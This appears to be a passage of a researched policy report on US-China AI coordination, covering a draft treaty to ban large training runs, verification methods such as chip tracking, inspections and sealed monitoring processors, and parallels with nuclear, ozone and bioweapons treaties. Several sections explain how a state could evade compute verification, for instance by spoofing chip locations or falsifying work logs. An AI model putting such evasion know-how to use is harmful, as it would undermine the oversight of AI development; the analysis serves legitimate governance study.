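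If these doubts reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to, say, 2.5, the countries are in an assurance game. Each should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so, which is a demanding condition. The paper leaves open whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will, but says China's behaviour does not justify such certainty. Rendall and colleagues agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They want the United States to avoid provoking a race and to work on safety alone and with others.

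Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not rule out carefully designed deterrence, but they expect more from cooperation. Either approach requires each government to know roughly what the other is training, and the 2026 dialogue has not yet given them a way to find out.

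## A proposed treaty to prevent superintelligence

A treaty could oblige the United States and China to show each other what they are training, which their 2026 dialogue does not. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would stop the training of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. The researchers argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that governments would not accept even a 10% chance of extinction from any other technology. They think the treaty would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in 2025, but admit that governments did not want it.

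### Who decides

Any country could join the treaty, but the United States and China would lead it as the only founding members of an Executive Council, which would act by consensus and could admit other members. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it might be a couple of years before somebody else caught up. The treaty therefore gives other countries a reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members.

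### What the treaty bans

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | The developer reports the run beforehand, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Above 10^23 operations, when retraining a model older than the treaty | Banned |

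The treaty would ban training runs that use more than a hundredth of the computation set as California's threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

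The treaty would also control chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (AI chips made by Nvidia) would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Each country would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

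Finally, the treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must supervise and which they must prohibit. A prohibition would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

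### One suspected training run

Suppose a member country other than the United States or China has hidden 10,000 H100s in an aluminium smelter, where their electricity use attracts little attention.

- **Day 0:** An electrician reports the chips through the treaty's confidential channel. The country must not punish the electrician, and other members offer asylum. The United States raises the matter with the country's government and informs the Council.
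- **Day 2:** By now the government must have acknowledged the complaint, since it had 36 hours.
- **Day 5:** The government's explanation is due. It replies that the machines forecast the weather.
- **Day 6:** The United States requests a challenge inspection, and China agrees. Officials may now watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
- **Day 7:** The country must admit the inspectors, whom both it and the United States have approved. They find the chips. An undeclared cluster of this size breaks the treaty whatever it is computing.

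The Council can then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. If the country refuses to cooperate, members should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless time is short. After that, any member may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the building. The attacker must publish its target and its conditions for stopping, and may not annex territory. Other members promise not to retaliate.

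At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in 28 hours, before the government has to acknowledge the complaint. By day 7, the chips could have done six times as many. They would need 117 days to reach 10^26, so the procedure is fast enough if danger starts well above the limit. A member could also request an inspection on day 0.

The procedure is much weaker against the two countries that matter most. A challenge inspection requires consensus on the Council, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. Each could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's data for their own intelligence work, and by letting any member use force without the Council's permission. But enforcement between the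 United States and China would then depend on threats, much as deterrence does without a treaty. A better rule would let an inspection go ahead unless every Council member objected, though either government might refuse to sign a treaty with this rule.

### Leaving the treaty and lifting the ban

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and other members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms would deter a government that intended to honour them, but one that expelled the inspectors would keep its chips and could pass the training limit within days. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option that they left out of the draft, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters.

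None of the fifteen articles contains a test for ending the ban. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years, and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- Development resumes in a cautious project that the whole world can monitor.

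Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. All members would meet every three years to review the treaty, but only the Council could change it. Changes would require consensus, so either founding member could keep the ban in place after everyone else was satisfied.

### How to check on a state that wants to cheat

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the violator is a government willing to spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. They want verification to make cheating much harder, for instance by making a banned training run take more than a hundred times as long. No single method can do that, so they combine several.

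**Tracking chips.** Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre and notice if it disappeared on the way. Tracking would work less well for chips sold before it began. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Future chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. The delay would show roughly how far away a chip is, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

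**Inspecting data centres.** Inspectors can count the chips in a declared building, install cameras and guard the exits. They would notice if somebody removed chips or changed the cables between them. But they can't inspect data centres they don't know about, and governments will resist visits to buildings that also hold military computers. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise against putting AI chips in sensitive military sites.

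**Satellites and power.** A big data centre needs cooling equipment and a large electricity supply, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s. But satellite images rarely show whether a building is used for AI, and a developer can spread one training run over many smaller sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each have as much computing power as one with 100,000. Each small site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. By a 2023 estimate, about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, so the smaller sites would not stand out.

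Small clusters are harder to find, but they also take longer to do anything forbidden:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When authorities should have found such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
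| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last column comes from Scher and colleagues' own plan for the search, and it makes the treaty's 120-day deadline for registering every cluster look optimistic.

The treaty would let registered chips run existing models but not train large new ones. Both tasks consist of simple arithmetic, which makes them hard to tell apart from outside. A government could disguise training as ordinary use if it accepted training that was perhaps 20% slower. Scher and Thiergart discuss three better ways to check what chips are doing.

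One approach is to divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry a chatbot's answers but not the huge volumes of data that chips exchange during ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors can check the cables without seeing any secret code. Better methods of training over slow connections would defeat this approach, which is one reason the treaty restricts research on them.

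Operators could also log their work, and a trusted data centre could repeat samples of it. This would expose a false log, but the two governments would first need a building and chips that both trusted with their secrets. The logs must also account for nearly all of a chip's time. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run logged as 10^25 operations may take 1.5 × 10^25. If an operator claimed these repeats but didn't make them, it could use the spare 5 × 10^24 operations for a hidden run five times the treaty's limit.

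The third check uses a small processor, sealed in a case with each AI chip, to monitor the chip. Opening the case destroys the chip. The processor could enforce many rules, provided that nobody had built a hidden flaw into it or the case.

**Talking to people.** Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that sensors miss, such as forbidden research or a falsified log. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies had around 5,000 technical staff in 2025, and perhaps only hundreds of them were critical to frontier work. Officials could stay in touch with most of them. Members of a small, loyal team might keep quiet, as might people who fear for their families, which is why the treaty offers asylum to relatives too. A secret project that uses AI agents for much of its research also has fewer people who might report it.

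Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to design and introduce:

| Method | Estimated time | Technical feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and counting chips on site | Under 1 year | High |
| Joint guarding of data centre exits | Under 2 years | High |
| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years | High |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | High |
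| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | High |
| Repeating samples of logged work | 1 to 5 years | Medium |
| Sealed monitoring processors | 2 to 5 years | Medium |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Under 1 year | High |

They had little confidence in most of these figures, which assume governments as determined as the United States was after the attacks of September 2001. Giving inspectors greater access can make up for some of the missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read the code on a chip does not need a sealed processor, but few governments would want to show a rival their best models.

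### How large the penalty must be

At L = 100, a state gains 6 by breaking an agreement that the other side keeps. If the chance of detection is q and the penalty is F, the penalty deters cheating only if

q × F > 6.

The penalty F must be above 12 if the chance of detection is 50%, and above 60 if it is 10%. If the prize of 100 stands for $1 trillion, these penalties are $120 billion and $600 billion. A state that expects the other side to cheat gains 18 by racing too, so F would have to exceed 36 at a 50% chance of detection, or 180 at a 10% chance, to stop it.

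The treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If foreign intelligence has narrowed the location of a secret site down to 40 buildings and inspectors visit 20 of them at random, they have a 50% chance of finding it. If there are 200 possible buildings, the chance is 10%. Intelligence that narrowed the 200 buildings to 40 would thus cut the necessary penalty from 60 to 12, and so would allowing 100 inspections instead of 20.

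Several weak methods can also add up to a strong one. If five methods each have a 20% chance of catching a cheat and work independently, at least one succeeds 67% of the time, and a penalty of about 9 is enough. But their failures are unlikely to be independent, because a secret site with smuggled chips and a loyal staff might evade all five.

The penalty must also come before the cheating succeeds, because a state that controlled a superintelligence might be impossible to punish. If detection takes six months and the project takes four months, q is effectively zero.

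These thresholds assume that a state values the agreement at 47 because it still expects half the prize after slow, safe development. If a government thinks the ban will never end, complying is worth nothing to it and cheating gains it at least 53. F would then have to exceed 106 at a 50% chance of detection and 530 at 10%. Clear and believable conditions for lifting the ban would therefore make it easier to enforce, but the draft is vague about them.

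### The main objections

Like any fixed compute threshold, the treaty's limits would become outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in a little over four years, what takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22, which the treaty does not monitor. At Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, that would take about two and a half years. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible. This is their main reason for restricting research. If the restrictions slowed the improvement to 20% a year, the same hundredfold drop would take 25 years.

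But averages can mislead, because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself.

Some dangerous research may need very few chips. A handful of people with ordinary computers could look for a different way to build AI, and data centre inspectors would miss them. Scher and colleagues reply that few people can do frontier research and most of them want to obey the law and keep their jobs, but they admit that small projects would be hard to detect. Millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI, so the treaty could slow such work but probably not prevent it indefinitely. In the United States, a ban on publishing ideas would also face a First Amendment challenge.

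AI progress has made this problem worse. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI research much, so their draft treaty mainly restricts training. AI now does a growing share of that research, so a treaty would also have to limit what existing models may work on, which Scher and colleagues concede requires more invasive checks.

Many people will object most strongly to the use of force, which the treaty permits even against countries that never signed it. Scher and colleagues answer that governments would act against a mortal threat anyway, and that written rules would make the threat of force clearer and the attacks more limited. Their argument is plausible when the target is a small country with a secret data centre and few allies, but much less reassuring when the target is a nuclear power or the evidence is wrong. The draft treaty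 relies on the right to self-defence in the UN Charter, but a training run is not an armed attack, which the Charter links to that right.

The treaty would also concentrate power. Two governments would control the rules, and other members would be bound by amendments they couldn't vote on. States would track researchers and know where almost every large group of AI chips was. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. That is a good reason to prefer some public control to none, but it doesn't justify giving two countries a permanent veto. Adding members to the Council could reduce this problem, though each new member could also block decisions.

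Finally, a long ban would delay cures, inventions and economic growth that more capable AI might bring. Scher and colleagues would keep today's models and encourage specialised ones, which would preserve some of the benefits. Whether a ban is worth the remaining loss depends on how dangerous careful development would be. Suppose two parties go slowly, share the prize equally and face a chance p of a catastrophe in which each loses L. Each can expect 50(1 − p) − pL, compared with zero if nobody ever develops the technology. Going slowly is then better than never starting if p is below a third at L = 100, one in seven at L = 300, or one in eleven at L = 500.

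A permanent ban would therefore be a mistake for these two parties at the 2% risk assumed for going slowly. Scher and colleagues think the real risk is far higher, and they count the loss to everyone instead of only the developers' share. They also want a delay rather than a permanent ban. They think a five-year delay might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't think anyone can be confident it would be enough. They wouldn't rely on AI to solve alignment during a short pause, because the first systems able to help might be misaligned.

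### A joint project

Rival governments could also build advanced AI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop such AI. Members would share the benefits, so they would have less reason to race each other. Their scientists would also see the work firsthand.

In the two-developer example, partners in one slow project would get 47 each, the same as when both go slowly on their own. But a partner could still take what it had learned and race at home, which would get it 53. The others would therefore need to track chips and look for secret sites. A joint project would permit more than a ban but need much the same verification. It would also put the most dangerous models in one place, where a single theft or accident could be disastrous.

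Scher and colleagues object that an international body would not know how to align a superintelligence any better than a company would. They would accept a joint project once the other conditions for lifting the ban were met. If careful development carried only a 2% risk, there would be little reason to wait for those conditions. The choice between the two designs depends mostly on how risky careful development would be, which nobody can yet estimate with much confidence.

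### A treaty ready for a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree to binding limits in normal times. They think the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept outsiders examining its confidential models and training. The draft treaty faces the second obstacle because it would require developers to show inspectors all the code and data for any monitored training run.

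Their alternative is to prepare treaty texts now and sign them after a crisis, when doing nothing has become too costly. They do not supply a text, but they name three things it would need:

1. Governments settle the main obligations, the wording and the general approach to enforcement in advance.
2. The text consists of separate parts, so that negotiators can choose those that fit the crisis and amend them later.
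3. Existing institutions are ready to carry it out, with new ones added only where necessary.

Governments could also agree in advance on red lines and on how they would respond if one were crossed. This resembles an assurance contract triggered by a disaster. Governments that would refuse a limit today might accept one that applies only after something has gone badly wrong.

Wilkinson and colleagues also studied why some crises lead to lasting rules. They say the 2008 financial crisis did so because it hurt all the major powers, its cause was clear, and institutions with the right expertise already existed. The COVID-19 pandemic was far deadlier but led to few lasting international rules or institutions, because governments argued about its origin and blamed each other. By these standards, the Hugging Face hack was a poor occasion for a treaty, because it did little damage and hit only a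 few organisations.

Waiting for a crisis is especially risky when the danger is loss of control, because a small accident may not change any government's mind and a large enough one may leave nobody able to respond. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second best and do not claim that a crisis would produce good rules. Preparing a text is still worthwhile because it requires few resources and does not prevent governments from agreeing sooner.

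Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China start before any crisis. They would first exchange information and set up secure channels, then announce large training runs to each other, and only later accept limits. The channel for incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is a small part of this plan. Registering chips and testing equipment would be more useful next steps, since some verification methods need years of development. Governments could sign a prepared treaty within days of a disaster, but without that work they would have little way of knowing whether others were complying.

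## What the same tools achieved for chemicals, nuclear power, ozone and bioweapons

Agreements on AI are too new to show whether they can last for decades, but some agreements on other dangers are old enough. American chemical companies adopted a voluntary code in 1989, and nuclear operators have inspected each other since 1979, backed by a strong regulator. Governments signed one treaty that nearly eliminated ozone-destroying chemicals and another that failed to stop the largest biological weapons programme in history.

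### A voluntary code for chemical companies

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the chemical industry as a whole, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt.

The code contained more than 100 management practices, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. It told companies to keep reducing waste but let them choose their own targets, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment. The association could expel members but had never done so, and one of its directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies that set their own danger thresholds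 and judge their own test results are in much the same position.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the emissions reports that US law requires from larger plants. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted what a plant of a given size and type would emit. They measured how far each company's emissions were above or below the prediction, and how that gap changed from year to year.

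Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Once the code was in force, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. Their results are therefore only weak evidence that the code did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the decade, and after 1990 progress sped up only among non-members. One possible reason is that membership made clean and dirty companies look alike, so outsiders put more pressure on companies that had not joined.

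Such comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) corrected for this more thoroughly and found that membership increased pollution. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents.

Many member plants also failed to disclose policies that the code required them to make public. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 plants with nine questions about these policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and only 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants phoned. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

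From 2005 the association required every member to pass an outside audit and to renew its certificate every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no effect on accidents.

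| Study | Years | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions, 3,606 plants | Members improved no faster, and perhaps more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001 | Toxic emissions, 3,278 plants | Membership raised pollution by 15.9% |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | Accidents, 2,963 plants | Membership cut accidents by 69%, or by much less under a second method |
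| Vidovic and colleagues | 1996–2010 | Effect of certification on emissions, 821 plants | None detected |
| Li and colleagues | 1996–2010 | Effect of certification on accidents, 1,136 plants | None detected |

The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies will more reliably keep promises that protect themselves, such as guarding a model against theft, than a promise to go slowly, which mainly benefits others.

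Certification probably achieved so little because the auditors examined management practices, so a company could pass without reducing its emissions. The auditors that AI companies are hiring under the White House accord could have the same problem, since they will check whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

The code may have improved the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did less damage to other chemical companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. A similar result for AI could be harmful, because a reassured public puts less pressure on legislators to pass a binding law.

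There are far fewer frontier AI developers than there were chemical companies in the sample, so a careless one should be easier to spot. But chemical companies had to report each plant's emissions to a public database, and nobody could have shown that the code was failing without those figures. AI companies do not have to publish anything comparable about their training runs.

### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

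In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Companies afterwards cancelled 100 planned plants, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, a presentation by a former nuclear executive (Wallace, 2011). The accident showed every operator that one company's mistake could ruin them all, and later in 1979 they founded INPO to inspect and advise their plants.

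INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants, and grades each plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare with the rest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes further pressure from the premiums charged by the industry's own insurer, NEIL, and from the government's power over operating licences.

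Insurance gives operators a direct financial interest in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all American reactors have to contribute. The blogger Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, which would make membership effectively mandatory.

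The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant down. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. During the shutdown, INPO wrote a damning letter to the company's directors, and top executives soon left. Embarrassing executives in front of their peers worked only once the shutdown was also costing the company money every day.

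In the two-developer example at L = 100, a regulator that could impose a shutdown penalty of 40 would need only a little more than a 15% chance of catching a lone racer, because the expected penalty would then exceed 6. Most executives would consider an awkward meeting a smaller penalty than the shutdown.

The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. None has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's chemical study, points out that when almost every company in an industry joins at once, researchers have no non-members to compare them with. INPO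 therefore plausibly made reactors safer, but the evidence for this is much less careful than the evidence against Responsible Care.

People have often proposed copying INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a similar body for oil companies, but the commission's co-chairman said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). For AI, *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers who work on domestic safety rules as quite optimistic about building on such examples.

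That optimism is partly justified. The frontier developers are also few, and a disaster at one could lead governments to restrict them all. But three of the conditions that helped INPO are missing:

- **Weak competition.** Most nuclear operators were regional monopolies whose prices the state regulated. They gained nothing by keeping a safety lesson from a company in another state. AI companies compete directly, and Anthropic withheld some of METR's most informative evidence because it could have helped other developers.
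- **A regulator that can close a plant.** No American agency has a comparable power written for frontier AI.
- **Losses that someone can insure.** Insurance can cover a hacked hospital but not human extinction. Even for smaller disasters, Trout expects insurers to guarantee only a minimum level of safety where companies gain a lot by being first.

INPO also didn't need to slow its members down. A reactor that runs safely for longer earns more, so safety and profit largely coincided. But an AI developer that delays a model for safety may lose its lead.

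### How the Montreal Protocol changed the game

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

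Ozone protection looks like a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that keeps using CFCs still benefits when others stop. Factories might also move to countries outside the Montreal Protocol. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) explains how the treaty's terms removed these incentives.

**Trade restrictions.** Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped selling CFCs to them or importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Staying outside costs a country little when few others belong, but once most of the market has joined, the country loses more in trade than it saves by continuing to use CFCs. Barrett calls this a tipping point, beyond which every remaining country does better by joining. The threat to cut off trade was credible because doing so also kept members' production from moving abroad.

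The Montreal Protocol took effect only once it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Like an assurance contract, this protected the first countries to sign from being bound before enough others had joined.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by rich countries paid their additional costs. China and India had held back until then, and both joined within two years.

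We can add the first two terms to the two-developer example at L = 100. Suppose a party that goes slowly cuts off trade with one that races, which lowers the lone racer's payoff by 20, from 53 to 33. It would then do better by going slowly, which gives it 47. But if both race, neither cuts off trade and each still gets 20, while a party that goes slowly alone gets 2. Trade restrictions therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each party should go slowly if it is more than 56% sure that the other will too. A minimum participation rule removes the risk of going slowly alone.

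Payments help when one side expects to gain less from restraint. In the earlier example of permanent chip controls, China expected only 35% of the prize under mutual restraint and gained about 8 by racing. The United States could pay China slightly more than 8 to go slowly and still get about 53, compared with 32 if both raced.

The Montreal Protocol worked very well. *Lessons for COP30*, an article critical of most environmental treaties, credits it with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Every UN member state has joined. A 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

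But the incentives were also unusually favourable. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country made them, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States was in a similar position to a developer in the two-developer example with L above 460, where going slowly is best whatever the rival does.

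Companies could also develop substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, could expect to offset some of its losses from a ban by selling the more expensive replacements. Customers did not care which chemical kept their food cold, and CFCs never had much military value. AI has no comparable substitute, because the capability that makes a model dangerous is often what makes it valuable. Specialised models for medicine or science could replace part of what people would lose under a ban, but not the strategic advantage that governments want.

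Trade restrictions carry over better to AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developing AI takes hugely expensive equipment and energy, in response to the objection that AI is intangible software. A treaty that included the main chipmaking countries could therefore deny chips to countries that don't join, as the draft treaty to prevent superintelligence would. That threat will weaken as China learns to make its own chips.

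Members can also tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a qualified majority vote, without ratifying a new treaty. An AI treaty would need a similar rule to keep its compute thresholds up to date, but the draft treaty gives the United States and China a veto over any lasting change.

Atmospheric measurements can reveal cheating on the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for about five years. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions had fallen by 2019. A secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, and taking five years to respond to one would be far too slow.

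### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it created no body to inspect for violations. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the programme operated inside Biopreparat, an organisation with civilian laboratories and factories that also made medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

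In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. Firm evidence of the scale of the Soviet bioweapons programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. A 1994 study of the outbreak found that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

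The Soviet Union therefore cheated for more than 15 years without a serious penalty. Its officials apparently believed that the United States had also kept a secret programme, though President Nixon had ended the American one in 1969. Without inspections, the Americans couldn't convince them otherwise. Inspections might have been enough if the Soviet leaders kept their weapons only because they distrusted the United States, but if they wanted the weapons regardless, the treaty also needed a penalty.

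Laboratories are hard to inspect because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and because companies fear that inspections will expose their secrets. The United States cited both problems in 2001 when it rejected a draft agreement on inspections after more than six years of negotiations. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* predicts that governments would still struggle to agree on new obligations.

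AI has the same overlap between civilian and military uses, and commercial secrecy is at least as strong. Large training runs are easier to detect than a germ laboratory because they need more conspicuous buildings and equipment, but this advantage will shrink as algorithms improve. Pasechnik's defection also supports the draft AI treaty's offer of asylum to whistleblowers, though he came forward many years after the programme began.

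AI's military value makes coordination harder than it was in these cases. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because his advisers considered them unreliable and the United States already had nuclear weapons. Neither government is likely to consider advanced AI as dispensable. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control on eight dimensions and judges AI less favourable for coordination on most of them.

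### Do treaties usually work?

Montreal and the bioweapons ban are extreme cases. In 2022 the lawyer Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first large statistical review of whether treaties achieve their aims. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for studies that measured a treaty's effects, and found 224, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. The researchers converted the results to a common scale so that they could compare, for example, one treaty's effect on child labour with another's on pollution. They analysed 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

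Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences if they don't comply.

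Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. One likely reason is that countries can see when another member raises its tariffs and can raise their own in response, which gives each member a reason to comply. A state that discovers a rival's secret AI project might also respond by racing, but by then the rival could have a decisive lead.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This suggests that verification alone may not be enough for an AI treaty. It might still be enough in an assurance game, where each country prefers to comply as long as the others do, because an average across many treaties can't rule out that exception.

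The finding about enforcement also rests on very few cases. ABC 17 News reports that only two of the five environmental treaties in the review had enforcement mechanisms, and that none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had them. The review therefore has no direct evidence on whether enforcement makes a security treaty work. States may also be more willing to accept penalties in treaties they already intend to keep.

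Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to do better, perhaps because the drafters did not have to weaken the text to satisfy everyone. This is a reason to start with the United States and China. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier think the attention and contacts that surround negotiations may matter more than the legal obligations that follow. A short AI slowdown might benefit from this, but a ban meant to last decades would have to keep working long after the attention faded.
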